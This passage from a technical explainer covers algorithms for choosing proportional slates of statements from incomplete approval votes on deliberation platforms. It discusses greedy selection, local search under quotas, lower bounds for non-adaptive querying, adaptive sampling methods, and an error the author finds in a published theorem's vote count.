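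The 100-participant example fits this pattern once D is removed, and removing it does no harm because A can always take its place in the best slate. In the order B, A, C, every participant approves an unbroken stretch. A slate ending in C covers 50 + 50 = 100 participants if B comes before it, and 60 + 20 = 80 if A does. The method keeps the slate with B and so avoids greedy selection's mistake. Real votes rarely fit the pattern exactly, since a single misread statement in the middle of someone's stretch breaks it, so the extension to votes that almost fit is important.

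Greedy selection does better if everyone approves many statements. Suppose each participant approves at least a third of the statements. Participants who are still uncovered have approved nothing on the slate, so all their approvals are for the remaining statements. At least one of those statements must therefore have the approval of at least a third of the uncovered participants, and each step leaves at most two thirds of them uncovered. After eight steps, at most 4% of all participants remain uncovered, so greedy selection covers at least 96%. Lindeboom and colleagues cite a bound of this type by Piotr Skowron and Piotr Faliszewski.

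The bound holds only if every participant, including those who dislike nearly everything, approves at least a third of the statements. More than half of the recorded answers in the Polis data sets were approvals, but we can infer little about those participants from an average. If every blank counts as a disapproval, the approval rate falls to about a tenth. Even if those approvals were spread evenly over the participants, the same argument would guarantee only 57% coverage.

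A platform can also look for the exact optimum with integer programming, a standard technique for problems with yes-or-no decisions. *Combinatorial Optimization* (Margonis, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives the usual formulation. A variable x(j) is 1 if statement j is on the slate, and y(i) is 1 if participant i counts as covered. The goal is to maximize the sum of all y(i), with at most k of the x(j) equal to 1 and each y(i) no larger than the sum of x(j) over the statements in S(i).

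*Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) describes how to solve programs for this class of scores by branch and bound. The solver first allows the slate to include fractions of statements, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on the coverage. It then splits the problem into cases, with a given statement either on the slate or off it, and drops every case whose upper limit is no higher than the coverage of a slate already found.

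The Uber discussion would need 2,118 variables, and participants with identical votes can share one. A modern solver can handle that many, so an exact answer for a few hundred statements seems realistic. There is little direct evidence for this, though, and the number of variables alone doesn't determine how long a solver takes. Lindeboom and colleagues' experiments don't test it either, because they compare their slates with those of other rules and with full coverage, not with a calculated optimum.

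### Quotas on kinds of statement

Besides coverage, an organiser may want the list to include one statement on safety and one on fares, or at least two by taxi drivers. Lindeboom and colleagues handle such quotas with a matroid, a collection of permitted sets that satisfies three rules. First, the empty set is permitted. Second, every subset of a permitted set is permitted. Third, if one permitted set is larger than another, the larger one contains a statement that can be added to the smaller one without breaking the quotas. The third rule means that any permitted set can be extended to the size of the largest permitted set. A simple limit of k statements is also a matroid.

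A half-built slate may not yet meet a minimum quota, so Lindeboom and colleagues adopt a solution by Tomáš Masařík, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron, which permits every set that can still grow into a complete slate within the quotas. If k = 3 and at least one statement must come from a driver, two statements by passengers are permitted but three are not.

The construction requires that each statement belong to only one category. Suppose a slate may include at most one statement per topic and at most one per language, and the available statements are one on safety in English, one on safety in French and one on fares in English. The last two can form a slate, but neither can be added to the first, because one shares its topic and the other its language. The allowed slates therefore do not form a matroid. A ban on contradictory statements generally does not produce a matroid either, since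 a statement may contradict two others that agree with each other.

Quotas lower greedy selection's guarantee to one half. The following example, adapted from Filmus and Ward, has 100 participants and requires one statement on each topic.

| Participants | E (safety) | F (safety) | G (fares) | H (fares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
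| **Approvals** | **50** | **49** | **1** | **49** |

Greedy selection picks E first because it has one more supporter than F or H. The second statement must be about fares. All of H's supporters already approve E, so H would add nobody, while G would add one person. Greedy selection therefore picks G. Together, E and G cover 51 people, whereas F and H would cover 98.

When a slate has one statement per topic, greedy selection covers at least half as many people as the best possible slate. When greedy selection chose a statement on a topic, the best slate's statement on that topic was also available, so the chosen statement added at least as many people as the other would have. Adding the best slate's statement after the greedy slate is complete would add no more people than adding it at that earlier step. Together, the best slate's statements can therefore add at most as many people as the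 greedy slate already covers, so the best slate covers at most twice as many people as the greedy slate.

### Swapping with a different score

Local search can correct early mistakes. It starts from any permitted slate and swaps one statement for another until no swap improves the score. In the original 100-participant example, starting from greedy selection's A and B, it would replace A with C and reach everyone.

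With the quotas, the search gets stuck at E and G. Replacing E with F lowers coverage from 51 to 50, and so does replacing G with H. The search can reach F and H only by replacing both statements at once. Filmus and Ward show that larger swaps don't solve this problem in general. If the search can exchange up to r statements at once, its guarantee can't exceed (k − 1)/(2k − 1 − r). For k = 8, that is 0.50 with single swaps and 0.54 with double swaps. This small improvement requires much more computation, because without quotas, a slate of eight from 197 statements has 1,512 single swaps and almost half a million double swaps.

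Their solution is to change the score that guides the search. E and H cover one person fewer than E and G, but 49 people approve both E and H, and those people stay covered whichever of the two the next swap removes. Filmus and Ward therefore give extra weight to participants who approve more than one chosen statement. If a participant approves i statements on the slate, they add α(i) to the weighted score, where

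α(0) = 0, α(1) = 1 − 1/e, α(i + 1) = (i + 1) · α(i) − i · α(i − 1) − 1/e

The first four weights are 0, 0.632, 0.896 and 1.057. A person's second approved statement adds 0.264 and their third adds 0.161, so both add value, but less than reaching a new person. Lindeboom and colleagues use e as the constant. Filmus and Ward use a slightly larger constant that depends on k, but note that e works almost as well.

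| Slate | Participants covered | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| E, G | 51 | 51 × 0.632 = 32.2 |
| E, H | 50 | 49 × 0.896 + 0.632 = 44.6 |
| F, H | 98 | 98 × 0.632 = 61.9 |

The plain score rejects the swap from G to H because it loses a participant. The weighted score accepts it, and the next swap, from E to F, leads to the best slate. The weight for two approvals can't be too low or too high. If it were equal to the weight for one, the search would stay at E and G. If it were twice as high, the search would move to E and H and stop there, with 50 people covered.

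Filmus and Ward prove that these weights restore the guarantee of 1 − 1/e for any matroid. Let W be a slate that no permitted swap improves under the weighted score, and O the best permitted slate. A theorem about matroids makes it possible to pair each statement on W with one on O so that every one of these k swaps is permitted. None of them raises the weighted score, so the changes from all k swaps add up to zero or less. The participants contribute to this total as follows:

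- Someone who approves a statement on O but none on W adds at least 1 − 1/e.
- Someone who approves a statement on W but none on O subtracts less than 1.
- Someone who approves statements on both subtracts at most 1/e.

The recurrence produces the last figure. A person who approves two statements on W and one on O, for example, loses 0.264 in each of two swaps and gains 0.161 in a third, a net loss of 0.368, which is 1/e. Now let a, b and c be the sizes of the three groups in the order of the list. Since the total is zero or less, (1 − 1/e) · a ≤ b + c/e. Adding (1 − 1/e) · c to both sides gives

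(1 − 1/e) · (a + c) ≤ b + c

The best slate covers a + c participants and W covers b + c, so W covers at least 63.2% as many.

In the worst case, the search may need exponentially many swaps to reach a slate that no swap can improve. Filmus and Ward therefore stop once the best available swap raises the score by less than a small preset percentage, which lowers the guarantee slightly. They recover the loss by running the search once for every statement, each time with that statement fixed on the slate. Lindeboom and colleagues omit this step because their version estimates scores from samples of participants, so every extra run would require more votes.

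*A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) extends the approach from coverage to all submodular scores, so a platform can also use PAV with quotas. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) describes a family of such searches that ranges from plain local search, with its guarantee of one half, to a version of Filmus and Ward's method. A search from this family comes as close to 1 − 1/e as desired, and the number of score calculations grows roughly in proportion to m · k.

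## Why is it not enough to show each person a random handful of statements?

Greedy selection and local search repeatedly check whether people who approve one statement also approve another. This check can only use votes from people who have voted on both statements, and a check involving three statements needs people who have voted on all three.

Soon there are no such people left. Suppose the 1,921 Uber participants had each voted on a random selection of the 197 statements, averaging 10.57 votes per person as they actually did.

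| Statements considered together | Possible combinations | Average number of people who voted on all of them | Votes per person needed to raise that number to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 103 | 10 |
| 2 | 19,306 | 5.0 | 45 |
| 3 | 1,254,890 | 0.22 | 74 |
| 4 | 60,862,165 | 0.009 | 95 |

For at least 78% of the triples, nobody voted on all three statements. Dealing out the statements more cleverly would not help, because 1,921 people with 10 or 11 votes each can cover only about 278,000 triples between them, even if no two people cover the same one. (In the real discussion some people voted far more than others, so the votes were less evenly spread than this.)

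Five people per pair is too few for greedy selection. In the 100-participant example, 20% of participants approve C but not A, and nobody approves D but not A. If only five people have voted on both A and C, there is a 33% chance that none of them is in that 20%, and C then appears to add as little as D. Overestimates do more damage, because greedy selection picks the largest of nearly 200 estimated gains. If 190 statements each have a true gain of 5%, about four of them will show a gain of 40% or more by chance.

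Even perfect information about every pair may leave the coverage of three statements unknown. Here are two possible discussions with the same three statements.

| Share of participants | First discussion | Second discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | approve X and Y | approve only X |
| 25% | approve X and Z | approve only Y |
| 25% | approve Y and Z | approve only Z |
| 25% | approve none | approve all three |

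In both discussions, each statement has 50% support, and 25% of participants approve both statements in any given pair. But 75% of participants approve at least one of the three statements in the first discussion, while everyone does in the second. If each person sees only two of the three statements, the votes can't be used to tell these discussions apart, however many people vote.

### A lower bound for a slate of two

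Halpern and colleagues use examples like this to prove that non-adaptive methods, which fix all their query sets before any votes come in, need many query sets. Showing each person a random handful of statements is a non-adaptive method.

In the simplest case, the slate has k = 2 statements. Half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. Nobody approves the other m − 3 statements. Each half is just large enough for justified representation (JR) to require a statement it approves, so the slate must contain statement 1 and either 2 or 3.

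The method can easily find the three popular statements, but all three have 50% support, so it can't distinguish them until somebody votes on two of them. One such person is enough to choose a good slate. If they approve exactly one of the two, those two statements form a good slate. If they approve both or neither, the two must be statements 2 and 3, and a good slate is the remaining statement plus either of them.

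Now suppose that each query set contains two statements and that the three popular statements are placed at random among the m. They form three of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a query set contains two of them with probability 6/(m(m − 1)). With m²/36 query sets, the chance that at least one contains two popular statements is at most about 1/6. In the other 5/6 of cases, the method must leave out at least one of three statements it cannot distinguish, and it leaves out statement 1 at least a third of the time. It therefore fails with a probability of at least about 5/18, or 28%. Halpern and colleagues claim a slightly weaker bound, that any non-adaptive method using fewer than about m²/36 query sets fails with a probability of at least 1/6.

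For the 197 Uber statements, m²/36 is about 1,080 query sets of two. A set of ten statements contains 45 pairs, which reduces the number to about 24 sets, or 24 participants. The Uber discussion had many times more participants than that, so this bound doesn't explain why its votes are inadequate. The example is unusually easy once somebody has seen the right pair, because any two popular statements have either the same supporters or none in common. Supporters of real statements overlap partly, and measuring a partial overlap takes many people per pair. The bound does show that a non-adaptive method needs about four times as many query sets when the number of statements doubles.

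### Longer slates

With a longer slate, the voters can be arranged so that pairs of statements don't provide any information either. For example, there could be 90 participants, a slate of k = 6 and seven popular statements.

| Participants | Statements they approve |
|---|---|
| 15 | only statement 1 |
| 15 | statement 1 and four of the other six, a different four for each person |
| 60 | two of the other six, with four people for each possible pair |

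Each of the seven statements has 30 supporters, and every pair has ten supporters in common. Differences appear only in groups of three or more. Six people approve statement 1 together with any given two of the others, but only three approve any given three of the others. JR requires the slate to represent every group of 15 people who agree on a statement, and 15 people approve only statement 1, so it has to be on the slate. A method that never shows anyone three of the seven statements can't tell statement 1 from the others, so it can only guess which one to leave out.

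If these seven statements are hidden among m, the number of query sets needed to include three of them together grows at least in proportion to m³. Halpern and colleagues obtain this growth rate from k = 6 upwards. By k = 10, the same approach gives m⁴, using eleven popular statements. Of every 298 participants, 32 approve only statement 1, 36 approve statement 1 and five others, 225 approve only two of the others, and five approve only the ten others. If the approvals are spread evenly over the ten others, each statement has 68 supporters, each pair shares 18 and each triple shares eight. Statement 1 therefore can't be distinguished from the others until somebody votes on four of the eleven.

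Halpern and colleagues' most striking bound is m¹¹, which means that doubling the number of statements would require 2,048 times as many query sets. Lindeboom and colleagues quote it without mentioning the slate size, but the construction needs a slate of at least 72 statements, too many for a useful summary. For slates of five to ten statements, the size a platform might show, these constructions give m² at k = 5, m³ from k = 6 and m⁴ at k = 10, which is still discouraging.

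They also concern the worst case, and failure in these examples becomes rarer as slates get longer. Someone who guesses which popular statement to omit will omit statement 1 one time in three when k = 2, one time in seven when k = 6 and one time in eleven when k = 10. A platform that could accept JR failing in one discussion out of ten could therefore accept the failure rate in the last example, though other votes might be harder.

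### Coverage needs a different example

A slate can violate JR and still lose very little coverage. In the example with 90 participants, a slate that leaves out statement 1 still covers 75 people, or 83%, while the best slate covers everyone. That is well above the worst-case ratio of 1 − 1/e (about 63%), so the example does not prove that coverage is hard to approximate from a random handful.

Lindeboom and colleagues therefore build on the k = 2 example, in which leaving out statement 1 halves the coverage. For an even k, they divide the participants into k/2 equal parties and give each party its own popular statements. Half of a party approves all of its popular statements except one, and the other half approves only that one, which they call the designated statement. The best slate takes one ordinary popular statement and the designated one from each party, and covers everybody. But a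 party's popular statements all have the same number of supporters, so a method can't recognise the designated one unless it has shown at least two of them to the same person. (If k is odd, one further group of n/k participants approves a single statement of its own, which is easy to find.)

From this they conclude that a non-adaptive method needs a number of query sets that grows at least in proportion to m² to reach a ratio of γ(1 − 1/e) with high probability. They state the theorem for every k of at least 2 and every γ between 1/2 and 1, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.32 to 0.63.

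The construction is an obstacle only if the required ratio is above one half, so it does not support that whole range. A method can cover half of the participants by choosing one ordinary popular statement from each party, and it can find those statements by popularity alone. When k is odd, the easy extra statement raises this threshold further.

| Slate size k | Coverage without any designated statement | Values of γ for which the example is an obstacle |
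|---|---|---|
| Any even number | 50% | above 0.79 |
| 3 | 67% | none |
| 5 | 60% | above 0.95 |
| 7 | 57% | above 0.90 |
| 9 | 56% | above 0.88 |

The example proves nothing for k = 3, because the starting point is higher than 1 − 1/e. A different construction might fill these gaps.

The theorem also doesn't give a usable number of query sets for a discussion of ordinary size. A method can find a designated statement by luck, and making that unlikely requires many popular statements in each party. With k = 8 and a permitted success rate of 5%, the proof requires 160 popular statements in each of four parties, or 640 in total, while the whole Uber discussion had 197. The last step of the proof also replaces an extremely small constant with 1. For a fixed slate size and success rate, this changes the factor in front of m² but not the growth in proportion to m².

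In Polis data, the number of statements tends to rise with the number of participants, so m² grows as fast as n · m, the number of votes in a complete table. Lindeboom and colleagues conclude that a non-adaptive method saves nothing over asking everybody about everything. This is true of growth rates, but in the Uber discussion m² is about 39,000 and n · m is about 378,000, so the bound would allow a saving of about 90% if its constant were 1. Lindeboom and colleagues leave open whether higher powers of m, like those for JR, also apply to coverage.

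### Choosing one winner from partial rankings

The same obstacle arises in elections with a single winner and ranked votes. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies such elections when each voter ranks only t of the m candidates. It assumes that the method can obtain exactly how the whole population would rank any t candidates it queries, so there is no sampling error.

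Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first places wins. Suppose that half of the voters rank three candidates a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every comparison of two candidates is then a tie. If a and b trade places in all the rankings, every comparison is still a tie, but b goes from having no first places to having half of them. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz build on pairs of elections like these to prove that no method can guarantee a better chance of finding the plurality winner than picking a candidate at random, even if it may ask about any m − 1 of the m candidates. The same holds for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

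Coverage is easier to learn than plurality, which a platform can't learn from any number of partial rankings. A platform could learn the coverage of every possible slate of k statements by showing each slate to enough people, although there are far too many slates for this to be practical.

Other rules for rankings need only pairwise comparisons. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower, so the total can be computed from the results for all pairs. But a method that must always find the Borda winner has to query every pair, even if it can choose each query based on earlier answers. For 197 candidates and query sets of ten, that takes at least 430 query sets. The model supplies exact population figures for each query set, so each one stands for a large sample of voters.

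A Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, takes far fewer comparisons to find. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz describe a method by Ariel Procaccia that runs a knockout tournament, then compares the survivor with every candidate it has not yet met. With 197 candidates, this takes at most 385 comparisons, instead of the 19,306 needed to compare every pair. The method works only because the result of each round determines which comparison comes next.

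## How many votes are needed if earlier votes decide what is asked next?

At each step, greedy selection only compares the slate built so far with each remaining statement, so it doesn't need data on how every pair or triple of statements overlaps. A non-adaptive method has to cover every slate that might come up, but an adaptive method can choose the first statement and then ask new participants about it together with the others.

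Lindeboom and colleagues turn this idea into a version of greedy selection for incomplete votes. Each participant answers a query set of t statements, where t is larger than k. Every step has four parts:

1. Put the current slate into every query set, and fill the free places with other statements until each statement appears in at least one set.
2. Show each set to ℓ participants drawn at random.
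3. For each statement not on the slate, calculate the share of those ℓ people who approve it and nothing on the slate. This share estimates its marginal gain.
4. Add the statement with the largest estimate.

In the 100-participant example with k = 2 and t = 3, if the first step chooses A, the second step can use the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Everyone who approves D also approves A, so the estimated gain of D is zero in any sample. C has a true gain of 20%, so a random sample of 20 people has only about a 1% chance of including nobody who approves C but not A. Twenty people per set are therefore nearly always enough to reject D.

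Choosing eight of the 197 Uber statements takes a total of 99 query sets, each with 20 statements, over all eight steps. The votes cast in that discussion would fill about 1,000 sets, so about ten people could answer each of the 99. In the last step, the ten people answering a set would vote on all seven chosen statements and on the candidate for the eighth place. If the same people voted on random statements, almost nobody would see all eight.

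### How many people should answer each set?

With ten people per set, the estimates still have a lot of sampling error, so the method may pick a statement with the largest estimated gain but not the largest true gain. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the true gain, the chosen statement's true gain is at most ε below the largest, because its estimate is at most ε/2 too high and the best statement's estimate is at most ε/2 too low.

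Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a bigger error. If ℓ people drawn at random each contribute a 0 or a 1, the probability that their average is off by ε/2 or more is at most 2 · exp(−ℓε²/2). Building the slate takes at most m · k estimates, so the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most m · k times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

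ℓ = (2/ε²) · ln(2mk/δ)

Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of people per set.

The coverage bound follows from the proof for exact votes. G(i) is the share of participants covered after i steps. The next step adds at least (OPT − G(i))/k − ε, which equals (OPT − kε − G(i))/k. The same proof therefore works with OPT − kε in place of OPT, and the final coverage is at least (1 − 1/e) · (OPT − kε).

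The earlier proof that greedy selection satisfies justified representation (JR) also applies here, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Because each chosen statement's gain may be ε below the largest, the guarantee now covers only groups that agree on a statement and make up more than a 1/k + ε share of the participants.

Each step needs at most 83 query sets, given 1,000 statements, a slate of eight, query sets of 20, a failure probability of 5% and a best coverage of 80%.

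| Permitted error per step (ε) | People per set (ℓ) | Votes in total | Guaranteed coverage | Limit on the size of a like-minded group with nothing on the slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.279 | 326 | 4.3 million | none | 40% |
| 0.1 | 2,536 | 34 million | none | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 10,141 | 135 million | 25% | 17.5% |
| 0.015 | 112,677 | 1.5 billion | 43% | 14% |

With complete votes, the corresponding guarantees are 51% coverage and a limit of 12.5%.

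### A gap in the published theorem

Lindeboom and colleagues claim much more for much less. Their theorem guarantees a share γ(1 − 1/e) of the best coverage, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of votes of order

(γ/(1 − γ))² · k · m · ln(km/δ)

For a fixed slate size and accuracy, this is of order m log m and doesn't depend on the number of participants n. With γ = 0.85, the formula allows an error of 0.279 per step, as in the first row of the table. Eight such errors can add up to 2.23, more than twice the whole population, so coverage isn't guaranteed.

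The gap comes from a change of units. One step of the proof counts coverage in people. If at least k people approve something, greedy selection covers at least k people, and the proof uses this to replace the total error kε with ε times the coverage. OPT and k then cancel out of the permitted error. In these units, an error of 0.279 is about a quarter of one person. But the next step applies Hoeffding's inequality to averages of zeros and ones, where an error of 0.279 is 27.9% of the population, or 2,790 people out of 10,000 participants.

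An extreme case shows that both the theorem and its proof are wrong. Let k = 1, and suppose that one person among 100,000 approves one of 1,000 statements and nobody approves anything else. The theorem applies here because its only condition on the votes is that at least k people approve something. For γ = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, the method shows each statement to 272 people, so there is a 0.27% chance that the approved statement is shown to its one supporter. If it isn't, every estimate is zero, and the method has to guess among the 1,000 statements. It succeeds less than 0.4% of the time, while the theorem guarantees 95%.

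A summary that misses one person in 100,000 would be acceptable, but Lindeboom and colleagues use a similar example, in which only one statement has any approvals, to show that every adaptive method needs a number of votes at least proportional to m. If that statement has few supporters, the number of votes must also grow as their share of the population shrinks.

The repair is to measure everything in shares. To keep a fraction γ of the usual guarantee, the total error kε may be at most (1 − γ) · OPT, so each step may be off by at most (1 − γ) · OPT/k. Substituting this into the formula for ℓ gives

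ℓ = 2k² / ((1 − γ)² · OPT²) · ln(2mk/δ)

*Noisy Submodular Maximization via Adaptive Sampling* (Singla, Tschiatschek and Krause, 2016) divides the error in the same way for a related problem, greedy selection when a program can only estimate the marginal gains. It allows an error of ε/k per step so that the selection loses at most ε overall.

For their example with 1,000 statements and γ = 0.85, Lindeboom and colleagues report a total of 432,920 votes. Their own formula gives 8 × 20 × 83 × 326 = 4,329,280, so they seem to have dropped a digit. Counting the query sets step by step lowers the figure to 3.2 million, because early slates leave more free places in each set. The repaired formula gives 1.5 billion votes if the best slate covers 80% of the participants, and four times as many if it covers 40%.

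These totals matter because a platform could instead ask every participant to vote on every statement, which takes 1,000 votes per person when there are 1,000 statements. If the printed total were right, the adaptive method would need fewer votes than this in any discussion with more than 432 people. Under the published formula, that threshold is about 4,300 people, and under the repaired formula it is about 1.5 million. The version in the May 2026 AAMAS conference proceedings contains both the change of units and the missing digit.

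### What the repaired bound means

As long as the best slate covers a fixed share of participants, the number of votes still grows only as m log m, however many participants there are. A platform doesn't know OPT in advance, but it can get a rough lower limit from the first step, because the best slate covers at least as many people as the most popular statement does. If 40% of a large sample approve that statement, the platform can safely plan with an OPT a little below 0.4.

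The 1.5 billion votes are enough, but nobody has shown that the method needs that many. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread in the answers, but the answers for a statement that adds 5% of the participants are mostly zeros, so the sampling error is smaller. The bound also assumes that all eight steps err by the maximum amount in the same direction.

The adaptive bound is loose compared with what complete ballots would require. Suppose a random sample of participants each voted on all 1,000 statements. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 24 billion billion possible slates of eight at once shows that 11,200 participants are enough for the same guarantee. They would cast 11.2 million votes, less than 1% of the adaptive total. The total for complete ballots also grows as m log m, even though this method is not adaptive.

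So the guarantee is no reason to expect that the adaptive method needs fewer votes. Its advantage is that nobody has to answer more than 20 questions at a time. The lower bounds for non-adaptive methods don't contradict the comparison, because they assume that t stays small while the number of statements grows. For a discussion with 20 statements, a platform should ask everyone about all of them. With 1,000 statements, hardly anyone would finish, and those who did would not be a random sample.

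### The same gap under quotas

Lindeboom and colleagues also adapt a local search that uses weighted scores and lets an organiser set quotas for kinds of statement. In each round, the algorithm includes the current slate in every query set, estimates the effect of every permitted swap and makes the best one. Participants now have to reveal how many statements on the slate they approve, because the weighted score depends on that number.

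Lindeboom and colleagues' theorem for this method has the same gap. Filmus and Ward's search, which assumes complete votes, stops when the best swap raises the weighted score by less than a small percentage. Lindeboom and colleagues multiply this percentage by n because they measure scores as shares of people instead of numbers of people, but a percentage is the same in both units. Their search therefore stops when the best swap adds less than a fixed amount β, however small the achievable coverage is.

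Suppose that in a population of ten million, three statements have 100 supporters each, with no overlap, and every other statement has one supporter. With k = 3, no swap can change the weighted score by more than about 0.00001. Any practical β is larger than that, so the search returns the slate it started with. That slate may cover three people, even though the best slate covers 300.

The earlier proof for local search adds up the effects of k swaps. If each swap can still raise the score by up to β, the final coverage may therefore fall short of (1 − 1/e) · OPT by up to kβ. A β of (1 − γ)(1 − 1/e) · OPT/k is small enough, which is 0.0095 in the example with 1,000 statements and OPT = 0.8.

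Estimating each swap to within a third of β then takes about 1.5 million people per query set. The search may need 365 rounds, which brings the total to about 900 billion votes. Lindeboom and colleagues report 952 billion, so the repair hardly changes the figure. Their β already shrinks as the slate gets longer and lacks only the dependence on OPT. The total is much larger than for greedy selection mainly because the search can take hundreds of rounds instead of eight and needs more accurate estimates in each.

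### Knowing when a slate is proportional

Halpern and colleagues use a similar procedure with the proportional approval voting (PAV) score, and they aim for extended justified representation (EJR) instead of coverage. Their method relies on the fact that a slate W satisfies EJR if no other statement would add 1/k or more to the PAV score per participant.

This follows from the first half of the earlier proof about PAV. If W violated EJR, some statement outside W would add at least n/k points in total, or 1/k per participant.

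This test works for any slate, even one a moderator picked by hand. Checking EJR directly is computationally hard, while this test needs only one number per statement. The test is stricter than EJR, so a slate can fail it and still satisfy EJR.

In the 100-participant example, the slate of A and D passes. Adding C would give 27 people a third approved statement, three people a second and 20 people a first, which adds 27/3 + 3/2 + 20 = 30.5 points, or 0.305 per participant. Adding B would add slightly less. Both gains are below the threshold of 0.5 for k = 2, so a search that started from A and D would stop immediately, even though the slate of B and C has a higher PAV score and covers everyone. The stopping rule guarantees only that a slate is proportional in the sense of EJR.

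Passing the test also guarantees a minimum average number of approved statements across the group, which partly answers the complaint that the test requires representing only one member. If a group makes up at least (λ + 1)/k of the participants and agrees on λ statements, its members approve an average of at least λ statements on the slate. For example, if the slate has eight places and three eighths of the participants agree on two statements, those participants approve an average of at least two statements on the slate.

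### The cost of adaptive PAV

When a slate fails the test, the method adds the statement with the largest gain and removes the one whose loss hurts least. As in the earlier proof, the possible losses from removing any one of the k + 1 statements add up to at most 1 per participant. If the new statement accounts for at least 1/k of that, the k old ones share at most 1 − 1/k, so the cheapest of them costs at most (1 − 1/k)/k. The swap therefore raises the score by at least

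1/k − (1 − 1/k)/k = 1/k²

No slate can score more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.72 for k = 8. So the search can make at most 173 swaps if its estimates are exact.

When votes come from random participants, the estimates must be accurate enough to detect an improvement of 1/k². By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes on the order of k⁴ people per query set, and there may be about k² log k swaps. Halpern and colleagues arrive at a total on the order of mk⁶ log k log m participants, each answering a whole query set.

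A slightly weaker goal, α-EJR, needs far fewer votes. Here α is below 1, and a group must be 1/α times as large before it can claim a place. Each swap then raises the score by order 1/k instead of 1/k², so there are fewer swaps and the estimates can be less accurate. For a fixed α, the bound falls to order mk³ log k log m. With the constants from Halpern and colleagues, the numbers for 1,000 statements, k = 8, t = 20 and δ = 0.05 are as follows.

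| α | Share of participants needed to claim one place | Upper bound on participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | about 700 billion |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | about 20 billion |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 700 million |

No discussion will ever have that many participants, so the theorem gives no usable sample size. It does show how the required number grows with m, and that adaptive questions avoid the high powers of m that non-adaptive methods need. Much of the requirement comes from protecting groups that claim several places. By the argument for greedy selection above, about 17 million participants are enough to guarantee JR for groups of 15.6%, roughly a thousandth of what the bound requires for EJR at the same group size.

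The one supporter among 100,000 is not a problem here, because EJR only protects groups of at least n/k people, and a random sample of moderate size will contain members of any such group. A guarantee stated as a ratio to the best coverage has no minimum group size, so the number of votes needed grows without limit as OPT shrinks. EJR is therefore easier to guarantee for a platform that can accept ignoring very small groups.

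### Reusing old votes

The basic version of adaptive PAV throws away every vote after a swap and starts again with new people. This keeps the statistics simple, because each estimate comes from a fresh random sample. But it wastes most of the information, since seven of the eight statements on the slate stay the same after a swap.

Earlier participants may not have seen the statement that has just joined the slate, but their votes can still limit how much they might add to a candidate statement's gain. Suppose a participant has seen the candidate and five of the eight statements on the slate, and approved the candidate and two of the five. If they would approve none of the three unseen statements, the candidate is their third approved statement and adds 1/3. If they would approve all three, it is their sixth and adds 1/6. Averaging these limits over many participants gives upper and lower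 limits on the candidate's gain.

Halpern and colleagues compute these limits several times, first using only people who saw the entire slate, then adding those who saw all but one statement, and so on. Including more people reduces the sampling error, but their incomplete answers widen the limits. They keep whichever combination gives the tightest limits.

Reusing earlier votes also creates a statistical problem, because those votes helped choose the current slate and are no longer an independent sample for judging it. A statement may have been chosen partly because the first hundred people happened to like it unusually well, and their votes would then confirm the choice.

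Halpern and colleagues solve this with a martingale argument. The next participant is drawn at random no matter how the method picks its questions, so the expected error of each new answer is zero. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift. They also require the limits to hold for every possible slate at once, so the limits apply to whichever slate the votes lead to.

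This caution raises the worst-case bound by a factor of order k, to mk⁷ log k log m. In the example with 1,000 statements, the bound is about ten times as high as for the version that discards old votes. The benefit comes in easier cases, where the method can act long before it reaches the bound.

### Asking about promising statements

The basic methods also show every remaining statement to the same number of people. If none of the first 50 people who saw a statement approved it, asking for another 100,000 answers about it is a poor use of voters' time.

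Halpern and colleagues' improved method fills the free places in each query set with the statements that have the highest upper confidence bound (UCB) on their gain, which is the largest gain still plausible given the votes so far. A statement can rank high because people like it or because few have seen it, so the method tests new statements as well as popular ones. It makes a swap as soon as the lower bound on the improvement is high enough, and stops when every upper bound is below the threshold for EJR.

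Singla and colleagues apply a similar idea to greedy selection. They first observe that an estimate only has to be good enough to decide what to add next. This doesn't help when two statements are almost equally good. Suppose the gains of the leading statements are 30%, 29%, 12% and 11%. Telling the first from the second requires detecting a difference of one percentage point, while separating the first two from the rest requires detecting a difference of only 17 points. Since the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, the second task takes about 1/289 as many.

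The TopX procedure looks for a group of up to k statements whose gains are clearly higher than the others', and greedy selection then adds a random member of that group. The usual guarantee still holds on average, because the k statements on the best slate have an average gain of at least (OPT − G(i))/k, and the leading group's average gain is at least as high as that of any k statements. A single run may do worse than the average, and two runs on identical votes may produce different slates, so an organiser would have to explain to participants why chance decided between their statements.

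Matching exactly what greedy selection would choose with complete votes can require far more votes. Singla and colleagues give an example with three items and two places. Items a and b are worth 1 each and 2 together. Item c is worth slightly less than 1 alone and about 1.5 with either of the others. Greedy selection picks a and b. To reproduce this result, a method must be certain that c is worse than a, and the number of samples needed grows without limit as the difference shrinks. If the method only has to reach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum, it can safely pick c, because 1.5 is 75% of 2.

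They tested the procedure on artificial data with 60 items and six places. Sampling all items equally took up to three times as many queries to reach the same quality. In a second test, more than 100 crowd workers per topic helped summarise 60 photographs of Venice. The workers saw the pictures chosen so far and two candidates, and said which candidate would improve the summary more.

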